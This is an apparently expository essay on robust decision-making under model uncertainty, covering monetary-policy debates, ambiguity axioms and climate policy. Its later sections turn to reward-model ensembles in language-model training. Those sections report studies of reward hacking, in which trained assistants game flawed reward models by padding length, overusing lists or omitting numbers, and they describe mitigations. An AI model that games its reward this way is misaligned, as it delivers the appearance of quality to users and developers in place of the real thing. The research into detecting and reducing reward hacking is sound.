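The best correction drops suddenly to zero once the policy might have no effect or the opposite effect. With limits of −0.99 and 0.99, the policymaker applies the full correction of 2, but with limits of −1.01 and 1.01, the policymaker does nothing. In the second case, doing nothing reduces the worst squared miss only from 4.08 to 4. But if the policy works as expected, doing nothing leaves a squared miss of 4 that the full correction would have removed.

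This supports an objection by Lars Svensson, who argued in 2007 that very unlikely models can determine what a robust policymaker does. Barlevy replies that nobody can call the worst case unlikely without the probabilities that the policymaker lacks, and that a policy designed for the worst case usually also does well in similar cases. The first reply is weak here because the policymaker doesn't need exact probabilities to see that it is giving up a large benefit in many cases for a tiny gain in one.

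In another of Barlevy's examples, worst-case planning leads to stronger action, but so does ordinary averaging. A policymaker has to offset a shock before seeing it, and knows only that between 0.5 and 0.9 of the previous period's shock will persist. If it knew the figure was 0.7, it would offset 0.7 of the previous shock. The worst-case policy offsets 0.77, because errors last longer and do more damage when shocks are persistent. A policymaker that gives 0.5 and 0.9 equal probability and minimises its average loss offsets 0.82. The stronger response therefore comes from the structure of the economy and does not require special attention to the worst case.

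### Sims's first objection: inconsistent choices

*Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (Sims, 2001) makes two objections to robust monetary policy, one of which is that worst-case choice can violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you would prefer one option to another however some event turns out, you should also prefer it before you know the outcome.

For example, suppose an agent thinks the probability of a recession is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and values every bet at its lowest expected payoff over that range. A ticket will pay 10 on one of two outcomes, recession or no recession, and a fair coin toss will decide which. Before the toss, the ticket has a 0.5 chance of winning whatever the probability of a recession, so the agent values it at 5 and will pay 4.90 for it. After the toss, the ticket's worst-case chance of winning is 0.4 whichever way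 the coin fell, so the agent values it at 4 and will sell it for 4.50, losing 0.40 for certain. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, in effect give a partial reply. They show that, in linear economies with quadratic losses, the robust rule is also the best rule for someone who believes the worst-case model. Within such a problem, the bank therefore behaves as consistently as anyone with a single set of beliefs. But Sims was concerned with consistency across a series of separate choices. In the ticket example, the worst-case probability of a recession depends on how the coin falls.

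Barlevy replies that consistency of this kind is a matter of taste. He sees no objective ground for calling a policymaker irrational if it learns that its choices break the sure-thing principle and still prefers them. He also cites work showing that people who maximise expected utility can be vulnerable to some kinds of Dutch book. His defence is reasonable for people choosing for themselves but less convincing for a central bank, which acts for everyone else. Sims argues that a central bank should meet a stricter standard than someone buying a washing machine.

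Defenders of robustness have a better reply when it uses a relative-entropy penalty. An agent with a single baseline model and a penalty θ ranks gambles by expected exponential utility, so it obeys the sure-thing principle. If its baseline probability of a recession is 0.5 and θ is 20, it values the ticket at 4.38 both before and after the toss. The two values match only if the adversary can distort the coin's probabilities as well as the economy's. If the agent trusts the coin completely and doubts only the chance of a recession, it values the ticket at 5 before the toss and 4.38 afterwards, and it loses 0.40 on the same trades.

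The agent can also avoid the loss by committing to a plan before the toss. In the experiments on interest-rate rules described above, Onatski and his co-authors have the bank commit to one rule at the start, so it never makes the second choice. Sims's objection is therefore serious for a bank that recalculates its worst case at every meeting, but it does not refute using worst-case analysis to choose a lasting rule.

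### Sims's second objection: the wrong doubts

Sims also argued that robust policy studies examined minor uncertainties and assumed away the major ones. They allowed for errors in the coefficients of a roughly linear model. In his view, economists knew much less about whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, and whether falling prices could push interest rates to zero and leave the central bank unable to respond. The studies he cited ignored the lower limit on interest rates and the role of government budgets in controlling prices. They also assumed that output above its normal level was as undesirable as output below it.

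Brainard's formula shows how a study can miss the larger effect of uncertainty. Suppose the shock averages 10 and varies slightly around that, with b = 1 and s = 0.5 as before. Uncertainty lowers the average correction from 10 to 8, and the extra correction for each additional unit of shock from 1 to 0.8. A model that describes only deviations from the average includes the second effect but omits the first. Sims pointed out that the studies used models of this kind.

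Hansen and Sargent's method is broader than this criticism suggests. Their adversary can shift the average of each shock in a way that depends on the whole history of the economy, so it can imitate many kinds of missing dynamics without choosing new coefficients. Onatski and Stock likewise allowed relationships to change over time and to be nonlinear. But in all these studies the altered model stays within some distance of the baseline, and no adversary changes the bank's measure of loss. If the bank is wrong to treat high and low output as equally bad, a worst-case search over models of the economy won't reveal the error.

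Barlevy's results support Sims on this point. He shows that changing what the policymaker is unsure about can reverse the advice, and concludes that economists usually have to solve for the robust policy separately in each application. The Federal Reserve study also supports Sims, since the benefit depended on doubting the right part of the model. Sims's second objection is stronger. Economists can use the formal method to calculate the consequences of a doubt, but someone has to decide which doubts to include, and the most important ones may be hard to express as small departures from a convenient model.

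Sims still recommended worst-case calculations as a way to find beliefs that would justify a policy, so that policymakers could ask whether they held those beliefs. Such beliefs do not always exist. Barlevy notes that in Bellman's lost-in-a-forest problem, no set of probabilities for the road's direction would make the path with the shortest worst-case distance also the shortest on average.

### What central bankers did with the idea

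In a 2006 speech, *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty*, Donald Kohn, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, described how policymakers had used both approaches. In the late 1990s, US productivity seemed to be growing faster, but the evidence was unclear, and so was the economy's sustainable level of output. Staff followed Brainard and recommended giving less weight to the estimated output gap. The committee that sets interest rates reacted mildly to unusually strong growth, and inflation stayed low.

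In 2003 the committee worried that inflation might fall so far that the economy would stay weak with interest rates stuck at zero. It cut its rate to an unusually low level and kept it there for an extended period. Kohn thought it might not have done so without this fear. He compared the decision to buying insurance against an unlikely disaster and said it resembled robust control, although he found much of the research on the subject "a bit technical and esoteric".

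Sims had accused the formal studies of leaving out this disaster. Kohn describes officials who used judgement to identify a particular danger and then gave it extra weight, rather than searching for the worst model within some distance of a baseline. Kohn's speech is evidence that worst-case reasoning appeals to policymakers, but it doesn't show that the formal method guided their decision or that the decision was right.

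### Climate policy

These methods suit climate policy because nobody has observed the damage that several degrees of warming would do. *Optimal Climate Policy When Damages are Unknown* (2020) finds that robust control may be beneficial if the assumed relation between temperature and damage leaves out possible catastrophes. Separately, it estimates that learning about this damage would be worth $750 billion.

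*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who decides how much carbon to emit and how much to spend on research into clean technology. Temperature rises with total emissions, and more research raises the chance of discovering a technology that ends emissions from production. The planner doubts the models of the climate, climate damage, the economy and research, and plans against an adversary who is penalized for distorting them.

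They find that more aversion to uncertainty can increase spending on research, but that extreme aversion reduces it. For example, suppose warming will cause a loss of 20 with probability 0.1, and a research project has an even chance of removing the risk. A planner without doubts would pay up to 1 for the project. With a relative-entropy penalty, the planner would pay up to 2.2 at θ = 10 and 2.7 at θ = 5, because the adversary makes the loss more likely, which raises the value of a successful project. At θ = 2 the figure falls to 1.4, and at θ = 1 to 0.7, because the adversary can now make the project fail with little penalty.

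Barnett and colleagues calculate the effects of several degrees of aversion without recommending one. They inspect the distorted probabilities behind each policy to judge whether the corresponding fears are plausible. Sims proposed a similar use for worst-case analysis.

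## Doubt about which model is right and doubt about all of them

A central bank that uses several models of the economy can be wrong in two ways. It may give too much weight to one model and too little to another, or the economy may work in a way that none of the models describes. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, call the first problem ambiguity and the second misspecification. They distinguish both from risk, the randomness that remains within a single trusted model. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, explains that an agent expects enough data to lead it to one of its models if it faces only ambiguity, but not if it fears misspecification.

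If an agent averages several models into one baseline and applies a single penalty θ to it, it discards information about where the models disagree. It would then treat a gamble that the models agree about the same way as one they dispute.

### Two adversaries

Suppose an agent has two models and gives them equal weight. Option B pays 10 or −20, and the probability of the loss is 0.02 under one model and 0.18 under the other, which averages to 0.1. Option C has the same payoffs, but the probability of its loss is 0.1 under both models.

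The two-layer criterion uses one adversary for each doubt. Write P_m for the probabilities under model m and μ(m) for the agent's weight on that model. The inner adversary distorts the predictions of each model and pays θ₁ per unit of relative entropy, which gives the model a cautious value:

v(m) = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + θ₁ KL(Q‖P_m) } = −θ₁ log E_{P_m}[exp(−R/θ₁)].

The outer adversary replaces the weights μ with other weights ν and pays θ₂ per unit:

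V = min over ν of { Σ ν(m) v(m) + θ₂ KL(ν‖μ) } = −θ₂ log Σ μ(m) exp(−v(m)/θ₂),

where both sums run over the models. Hansen and Sargent introduced this pair of penalties in 2007.

| θ₁ (doubt about every model) | θ₂ (doubt about the weights) | Value of C | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no doubt | no doubt | 7 | 7 |
| no doubt | 20 | 7 | 6.86 |
| no doubt | near zero | 7 | 4.60 |
| 20 | no doubt | 4.03 | 4.46 |
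| 20 | 20 | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| 20 | near zero | 4.03 | 0.27 |

Doubt about the weights never affects C, because C's loss probability does not depend on them. This doubt does lower the value of B, but only slightly at θ₂ = 20.

More surprisingly, the agent in the fourth row, which doubts every model but trusts the weights it gives them, prefers B, the gamble that its models disagree about. Both gambles have a total variance of 81, but 5.76 of B's variance comes from not knowing which model is right, and this agent is cautious only about the other 75.24.

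Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, shows that this split determines the agent's caution when stakes are small. If a share D of a gamble's variance comes from disagreement between models, the agent behaves as if it had a single penalty θ, with

1/θ = (1 − D)/θ₁ + D/θ₂.

For B, D is only 7 per cent, so doubt about the weights has little effect. If the agent had to accept a hundred independent draws of B, all with the same unknown loss probability, D would be 88 per cent, because chance variation partly cancels out across draws while an error about which model is right affects every draw.

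Since D differs between gambles, no single θ fits an agent with unequal penalties. Reproducing the fourth row with the average model as the baseline requires a θ of 20 for C and about 22.5 for B.

### When the two layers become one

In the fifth row, the penalties are equal and the agent values B and C at 4.03, the same as under a single penalty of 20 on the average model. This follows from the formulas. If θ₁ and θ₂ both equal θ, then exp(−v(m)/θ) is just E_{P_m}[exp(−R/θ)]. The outer formula averages these over the models, which gives the expectation under the average model, so

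V = −θ log E_{P̄}[exp(−R/θ)], where P̄ is the average model.

The adversaries' choices combine in the same way. The outer adversary raises the weight on the pessimistic model from 0.50 to 0.60. The inner adversary raises the loss probability from 0.18 to 0.50 under the pessimistic model and from 0.02 to 0.08 under the other. Together these give a loss probability of 0.33, the same as a single adversary would choose.

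Hashidate proves the converse, that if the agent gives weight to more than one model, the two penalties amount to a single relative-entropy penalty only when they are equal. Also, when the inner layer uses relative entropy with a penalty of θ, the exponential with the same θ is the only continuous, increasing function for the outer layer that reduces the two layers to one for every set of models and weights.

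The collapse is convenient because the agent needs only one parameter and one average model. But it removes any special aversion to ambiguity. As long as the average model stays the same, the agent values every gamble the same way, however much the component models disagree. There is also no obvious reason for the penalties to be equal. An investor who distrusts two market forecasts may be much more or less confident in her judgement of the forecasters. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) therefore treats errors in the average model's predictions and errors in the prior as separate problems.

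### The axioms behind the formulas

Decision theorists use axioms to state which patterns of choice would make an agent behave according to a given formula. The central axiom of expected utility theory is independence, which requires an agent that prefers one gamble to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third gamble.

As Hansen and Sargent explain in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened this axiom in 1989 by requiring it only when the third option does not depend on anything with unknown probabilities. They also added aversion to uncertainty, which says that an agent indifferent between two gambles never objects to letting a fair coin choose between them. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a bet on red seems as good as a bet on black. If a coin chooses the colour, the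 chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the agent may prefer the coin.

These axioms and some standard conditions together imply that the agent plans for the worst model in some set, as robust central banks do. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, and the third row of the table is an example.

Even the weakened axiom is too strong for an agent with a relative-entropy penalty. With a single baseline probability of 0.1 and θ = 20, the agent prefers a certain 5 to the whole of B, but it would rather put 39 per cent of a divisible stake into B than take the 5. Mixing B with a certain payoff has reversed its preference. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) therefore required less. If both gambles are mixed with the same certain payoff, changing that payoff must not reverse the preference, but changing the proportions may. The result is variational preferences,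 under which the agent minimises

E_Q[R] + c(Q)

over all models Q, where c is a convex penalty. Maxmin is the special case in which c is zero inside a set of models and infinite outside it.

Strzalecki (2011) showed in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that the sure-thing principle, which Sims accused worst-case planners of violating, singles out relative entropy from all these penalties. If an agent with variational preferences obeys this principle, at least three separate events matter to it, and a technical continuity condition holds, then its penalty must be c(Q) = θ KL(Q‖P) for some baseline P and some θ, which may be infinite.

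In the proof, the sure-thing principle makes the agent maximise the expectation of some function φ of utility. Variational preferences require that adding the same amount to every utility leave the agent's ranking unchanged. Both conditions hold only if φ is a straight line, in which case the agent has no doubt, or a negative exponential.

The uncertain "state" in these theorems may be tomorrow's outcome or the identity of the right model, so the theorems do not determine which doubt the agent has. Hansen and Sargent point out that if the state is a model's parameter, the axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues and of Strzalecki describe doubt about the prior, although fear of misspecification originally motivated the formula.

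Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, handle this by separating two kinds of model. Structured models, such as a theory of inflation, are ones the agent has substantive reasons to take seriously. Unstructured models have no such backing and only represent ways the structured ones might be wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the unstructured models a "protective belt".

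Their agent first compares the options cautiously under each structured model. At θ₁ = 20, B is worth 8.65 under the optimistic model and 0.27 under the pessimistic one, so it is better than a certain 5 under the first and worse under the second. Since the agent still has to choose, it uses the lower value, 0.27, and takes the 5 (last row of the table). If the agent trusts its structured models completely, the criterion becomes plain maxmin, under which B is worth 4.60. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call such an agent neutral towards misspecification, though it is still cautious about which model is right.

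Economists can prevent the inconsistency that Sims criticised by enlarging a maxmin agent's set of models to include every combination of one model's predictions for today with another's for tomorrow. But Hansen and Sargent show that if the set also contains all models within some relative entropy of the structured ones, enlarging it this way adds a vast number of models that the agent has no reason to fear. They therefore use a set of models to represent ambiguity and a penalty to account for misspecification.

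### Telling doubt from a taste for safety

Strzalecki notes that an agent's choices among gambles without known probabilities cannot show whether it doubts its model or dislikes risk, because a relative-entropy penalty is equivalent to exponential utility.

Gambles with known probabilities can separate the two. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic test in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn.

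Suppose a correct guess pays 20 and a wrong one pays nothing. An agent that cares only about its average reward but doubts its model of the second urn (θ = 20) values a bet on the first urn at 10 and a bet on the second at 7.60. An agent with exponential utility (α = 1/20) and no doubts values both bets at 7.60.

Strzalecki proposes using this difference to measure θ. An experimenter first finds the sure amount that a person values as much as a bet on the known urn, and uses it to infer the curvature of the person's utility. The experimenter then finds the equivalent amount for the unknown urn and uses it to infer θ. Economists could compare this θ with the value they calibrate from asset prices.

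The test assumes that people believe the experimenter about the first urn and apply no penalty to it. It also does not show which doubt they have. Someone may avoid the second urn because its proportions are unknown, which is ambiguity, or because the draw might be rigged in some way they haven't thought of, which is misspecification.

Hashidate proposes separating these by comparing gambles with different values of D. A gamble that all the person's models agree about reveals θ₁, and one that they disagree about then reveals θ₂. But the experimenter has to know which models the person has in mind and how much weight the person gives each one. Finding this out may be harder in practice than measuring the person's caution.

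### Doubt that responds to evidence

In the formulas so far, θ₁ stays fixed even if the agent's models predict well for years. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets it change. His agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule and trusts them, as in the fourth row of the table, but sets its doubt about the models according to how well they fit the data:

1/θ₁ = L/(ct).

Here t is the number of observations, c is a positive constant, and L is the log of the likelihood ratio between the best-fitting model in a wider set, which includes the truth, and the best-fitting model on the agent's own list. If one of the agent's models is right, L/t goes to zero and so does the doubt. If none of them can match the data, L/t converges to a positive number.

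In Lanzani's example, an agent can bet 1 on a coin landing heads or tails, at even odds, or stay out. It has two models, in which the probability of heads is 0.9 and 0.4, but the true probability is 0.6. The truth is closer to 0.4 than to 0.9 in relative entropy, so an ordinary Bayesian becomes convinced that the probability is 0.4. It then keeps betting on tails indefinitely and loses 0.2 per toss on average, although it would lose nothing by staying out.

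In Lanzani's version, L/t approaches 0.081, the relative entropy between the truth and the better model. If c is below 0.2, θ₁ falls below about 2.5, and the agent then values a bet on tails at less than zero and stays out. Doubting a model doesn't give the agent a better one, so it still misses the average of 0.2 it could have earned by betting on heads.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c for each problem, under this rule the agent's long-run average is never much below what it could guarantee under every possible outcome, and is close to the best achievable if one of its models is nearly right. In some problems, a rule whose doubt grows more slowly or more quickly relative to L/t loses one of these properties. If the agent's models are wrong and its behaviour settles, it acts like an ordinary Bayesian when it is too insensitive to poor fit, and plans for the worst outcome its models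 allow when it is too sensitive.

The behaviour may also never settle. A central bank may follow a conservative policy whose results its models explain well, lose its doubts about the models, and adopt a more aggressive policy whose results they explain badly. Its doubts then return, and it goes back to the conservative policy.

The guarantees hold only if the same model fits best whatever the agent does. They do not cover cases like the machine that has only run at low speed, where a good record could reduce the agent's doubt just before its models fail.

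### When doubt changes nothing

Fear of misspecification does not always require a different choice. In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) consider a researcher who wants to estimate a quantity such as the average effect of a treatment, but whose model of the data may be wrong. For example, the people in the trial may differ from those who would later receive the treatment.

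The researcher plans for the worst parameter value and the worst distribution of the data, with a relative-entropy penalty on distributions that depart from the model. She can also rule out distributions that violate the features of the model that she trusts, such as the averages it predicts. Andrews and colleagues provide axioms for combining the penalty with this hard limit.

Andrews and colleagues find that ordinary maximum likelihood is still the best method in large samples if the researcher minimises squared error and either imposes no such restrictions or restricts only averages. If she also trusts the model's predictions about variances or other higher moments, she should adjust the maximum likelihood estimate. Economists who fear misspecification often discard most of their model's predictions and fit only a few averages, which Andrews and colleagues consider a mistake unless the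 fear is extreme.

The earlier control problem gives some intuition. With a squared loss and a symmetric shock, the adversary can push the error in either direction. The cautious value of the loss is therefore best when the average error is zero, at every θ for which that value is finite. Doubt raises the expected loss, but shifting the estimate would raise it further.

### What a prior leaves out

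An agent that updates a prior over hypotheses by Bayes' rule has an answer to which hypothesis is right. After 1,000 tosses, the Bayesian in the coin example will typically give the 0.9 model a weight of about exp(−230). Even an outer adversary could barely restore weight to that model, since doing so would take about 230 units of relative entropy. The agent is still losing money even though it has practically no doubt left about the weights.

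More data cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule only moves weight between hypotheses that the prior already includes. When the truth is not among them, the weight typically concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy, which can still lead to the wrong bet, as in the coin example.

A wider prior helps. If the agent had included 0.6 among its hypotheses, it would have learned to bet on heads. But Hansen and Sargent argue that even the flexible, infinite-dimensional priors of nonparametric statistics exclude most possible models, because such a prior has to put all its weight on a meagre set, one that is small in a topological sense.

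A prior that excludes the exact truth can still include models close enough for any practical purpose. But the agent's posterior weights add up to one even if none of its hypotheses is close, so high confidence in one hypothesis is not evidence that the list was adequate. To guard against an inadequate list, the agent needs something besides the prior, such as a penalty on each model's predictions or a test of how well the best hypothesis fits. The same is true when the hypotheses are reward functions, except that observed outcomes may not show that all of them are wrong.

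## Uncertain reward models: the average, the minimum and the cases between

A reward model scores each response but doesn't indicate how reliable the score is. Developers can estimate this by training an ensemble of models on the same data with different random seeds. Where the models' scores differ, some of them must be wrong, and the spread of scores can serve as a probability distribution over the true reward. The agent's problem then resembles the earlier gambles, except that the agent is unsure how much a known outcome is worth rather than which outcome will occur.

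Suppose ten reward models score one response. Eight give it 2 and two give it −1. Training a language model requires combining these scores into a single number, which depends on how much weight the two low scores get.

### Three ensemble rules in one formula

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply the earlier identity to p, the distribution over the reward r, which here consists of ten equally likely scores. The adversary now distorts p, and the worst case is

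−θ log E_p[exp(−r/θ)].

They call this the effective reward because it replaces the single score in training. Its special cases include three rules that developers had been using as heuristics: the mean score (when θ is very large), the minimum score (when θ is near zero) and, if p is normal, the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

| θ | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2θ) | Effective reward with the opposite sign |
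|---|---|---|---|
| no doubt | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 1.79 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 | 1.94 |
| near zero | −1 | no lower limit | 2 |

At θ = 1 the adversary raises the dissenters' combined weight from 0.2 to 0.83. The variance rule penalizes too little here, because it treats a minority far below the mean the same as one far above it.

At θ = 0.25 the adversary puts practically all the weight on the dissenters. This gives −1 plus a penalty of 0.25 × log 5, or 0.40, so the effective reward is −0.60. The variance rule gives −1.48, which is lower than any member's score. The rule is exact for a normal distribution, which has no lower limit, so the adversary can keep shifting it down as θ falls. With the actual ensemble, the adversary can do no worse than −1. (Hahami and colleagues divide by nine instead of ten when they calculate the variance, which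 would make the figure −1.80.)

This flaw can make the variance rule rank a clearly worse response higher. If all ten members score another response −1, its variance is zero and the rule values it at −1. At θ = 0.25, the rule therefore ranks it above the response that eight members score 2 and none scores below −1. The exact formula never produces this error, because raising a member's score can only raise the effective reward.

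Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate the shape of the distribution from a few scores. This is reasonable when θ is large compared with the spread of scores. In the example, the rule's value falls below the minimum once θ is less than 0.3.

### When uncertainty raises the reward

Hahami and colleagues also derive the reversed, risk-seeking formula, θ log E_p[exp(r/θ)], under which uncertainty raises the effective reward. They start from a common way of treating control as statistical inference, in which a response with reward r is "optimal" with a probability proportional to exp(r/θ). They average this probability over the possible rewards and apply Bayes' rule with the reference policy as the prior. The result is a policy that favours responses likely to be optimal. Training on the reversed formula produces the same policy.

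An average of exponentials depends mostly on the highest scores. If nine members score a response 0 and one scores it 10, the mean is 1. At θ = 1, the reversed formula gives 7.70 and the cautious formula gives 0.11.

Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic version as the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward, given their assumption about optimality and no concern for robustness. The optimism comes mostly from that assumption, since Bayes' rule alone does not imply it. An agent that maximises its expected reward minus a policy penalty, and averages over its reward hypotheses, will use the mean reward, because the reward enters that objective linearly. Optimism is also the wrong direction of adjustment for preventing reward hacking, since a policy under strong optimisation tends to find the responses that one faulty member of the ensemble overrates.

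### Scores need a common zero

Any cautious rule has to compare one member's scores with another's, but the training data don't determine how to compare them. People's choices between pairs of responses reveal only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. A member would fit the data equally well if 5 were added to all its scores for a prompt.

Suppose one member scores response A 3 and response B 0, while another scores A 0 and B 1. The minimum is 0 for both responses. If the second member's scores both rise by 5, the minimum is 3 for A and 0 for B, so the agent picks A. If the first member's scores rise by 5 instead, the minimum is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the agent picks B. The mean score is higher for A in all three cases.

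Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the scores in each pair towards zero. This makes the ensemble members comparable, but the choice of where to put the zero determines what a cautious agent falls back on when its reward hypotheses disagree, as earlier work on robots had found.

### Inverse reward design

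An ensemble's disagreement comes from random seeds. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead obtained a distribution over rewards by considering where the designer had tested the reward she wrote. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training map contains none.

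The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. A candidate for the true reward is probable if the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training map scores well under that candidate, compared with other possible behaviour. A candidate that heavily penalises lava and one that rewards it give the same scores on a map without lava, so both remain as probable as before. The robot draws a sample of candidates from this distribution and picks the path whose worst score across the sample is highest.

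On test maps that were 5 per cent lava, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. The method did worse when the designer wrote the reward in terms of a classifier's output, because the classifier labelled some lava squares as targets. The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking, in which two sensors agreed in training but not in the test. The robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

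The robot can look for the worst candidate over a whole path or separately at every step, and this choice mattered a great deal. Suppose a path has two steps, and one candidate scores them 1 and −1 while another scores them −1 and 1. The whole path is worth 0 under either candidate, but taking the worst score at each step gives −2. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, but it worked much better, probably because no single candidate in a limited sample penalises every kind of dangerous square. The effective reward for language models is similar, because the adversary can choose different ensemble members for different responses.

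The other detail was what the candidate reward functions all score as 0. If every candidate scores the starting position 0, an unsure robot stays where it is. If every candidate instead scores the average training experience 0, an unsure robot looks for terrain like that in training. The second choice worked best in the experiments, where a familiar route was usually available.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as much as lava, because both are unfamiliar. Their method also requires a prior that includes a reward close to the true one. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, for example, probably no reward in their linear family would fit what the designer wanted.

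### Ensembles for language models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance rule in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and trained much smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of responses. They also ran a version in which they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in their random seeds.

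They first used the ensembles for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved the true score by about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by about 75 per cent with flipped labels. The minimum and the variance rule showed no sign of reward hacking. With flipped labels, however, selecting by the mean eventually led to lower true scores as n grew.

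In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking, but they removed it only when combined with a small policy penalty (τ = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty of τ = 0.2 to remove it, which noticeably lowered performance.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting θ equal to τ for simplicity, so that developers need not tune the variance rule. With τ = 0.01, the rule would then subtract 50 times the variance, whereas Coste and colleagues subtracted half the variance in best-of-n sampling and a tenth of it in one of their reinforcement learning tests. Coste's settings suggest that the two penalties should differ, and Hahami and colleagues do say that they have different roles and need not be equal.

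Eisenstein and colleagues reached less hopeful conclusions with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. But on two of the tasks, when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their highest-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

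Ensembles with varied pretraining did best. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the responses they picked above the original model's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3 per cent for single reward models. Most of these gains came from averaging. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

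Eisenstein and colleagues also found forms of reward hacking that no ensemble prevented. An assistant trained for helpfulness gave about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length under one reward and omitted numbers under another. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalise.

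This problem was less likely in Coste's experiment because its label errors were random. People who compare responses may share a bias toward long or tidily formatted ones, which every reward model then learns.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) introduces a newer method that shrinks an uncertain reward instead of subtracting from it. The method divides an action's estimated value by one plus a multiple of two spreads, one across an ensemble of value estimates and the other across human ratings. Singha tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where three trap squares offered a deceptive reward of 4 and the goal offered 10. In the last 100 episodes, a standard learning agent visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average and Singha's agent visited them 274.0 times, a reduction of 93.6 per cent.

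This is weak evidence that the method would detect a wrong reward in practice. The human ratings came from three simulated annotators, and Singha made one of them far noisier at the traps (a standard deviation of 1.0) than elsewhere (0.2). The uncertainty signal therefore marked the traps by design. On a smaller grid, using the ensemble alone still cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4, so not all of the effect came from the annotators. But the returns reported for that grid are inconsistent. Singha gives the agent's observed return as 9.1, its true return as −4.0 and the gap between them as 3.2.

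Division also works only for positive values. If an action has an estimated value of −10 and the divisor is 2, the result is −5, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. Like the minimum, the method depends on where the designer sets the zero point.

### Disagreement between users

If the ten scores in the first example came from ten users instead of ten reward models, perhaps none of them would be wrong. The response would please eight users and annoy two. More data could resolve uncertainty about the true reward, but it would not make these users agree. An effective reward of 0.43 would then reflect extra concern for the two unhappy users.

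In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the entropic formula to users' ratings in this way. A language model writes several responses to each prompt, and their method picks the one with the highest effective reward. One variant takes the responses whose effective reward is close to the highest and picks the one that users disagree about least. In the human tests, one group of raters supplied the scores for choosing a response and another group judged the result.

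| Method | Mean rating, all prompts | Spread between raters | Mean rating, most disputed fifth of prompts | Spread between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 7.56 | 0.67 | 7.62 | 1.00 |
| Highest effective reward | 7.84 | 0.60 | 8.18 | 0.74 |
| Least disputed of the near-best | 8.08 | 0.55 | 8.34 | 0.65 |

Surprisingly, the cautious methods raised the average, even though a cautious rule gives up some average reward to avoid low scores. The likely reason is the optimizer's curse, which is stronger when there are few raters and their opinions vary widely. Similarly, Zou and colleagues show that establishing the average quality of a disputed response takes more ratings. So part of the benefit probably comes from better estimates and would shrink with more raters.

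Human ratings are expensive, so Zou and colleagues also tested a substitute. They reworded each response without changing its substance and measured how much a reward model's score changed. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, and 64 of its top 100 prompts were also among the 100 on which people disagreed most. They recommend it for finding prompts that need human attention, not for measuring how much people disagree.

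They can also add a second layer of caution over three reward models, in the same form as the outer adversary in the two-layer criterion. Compared with picking the highest average, the basic method then improved the combined score on 278 of 500 prompts and lowered it on 49. But the same three reward models were used both to choose and to score the responses, so this test cannot reveal errors they share.

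### The confidently wrong reward

Suppose every member of an ensemble gives a score of 12 to an action whose true value is −100. The adversary can only reweight the members' scores, so the effective reward is −θ log exp(−12/θ) = 12 for every θ. The mean and the minimum are also 12, and the variance is zero.

Caution can even make the agent more likely to take this action, because penalising disagreement favours whatever the members agree on, including their shared mistakes. Suppose half the members score an honest alternative at 10 and the other half at 16. Its mean is 13, so an agent that uses the mean picks it. At θ = 3 the alternative's effective reward is 11.7, so the cautious agent takes the action worth −100 instead. The agent switches to that action when θ falls below about 4.2.

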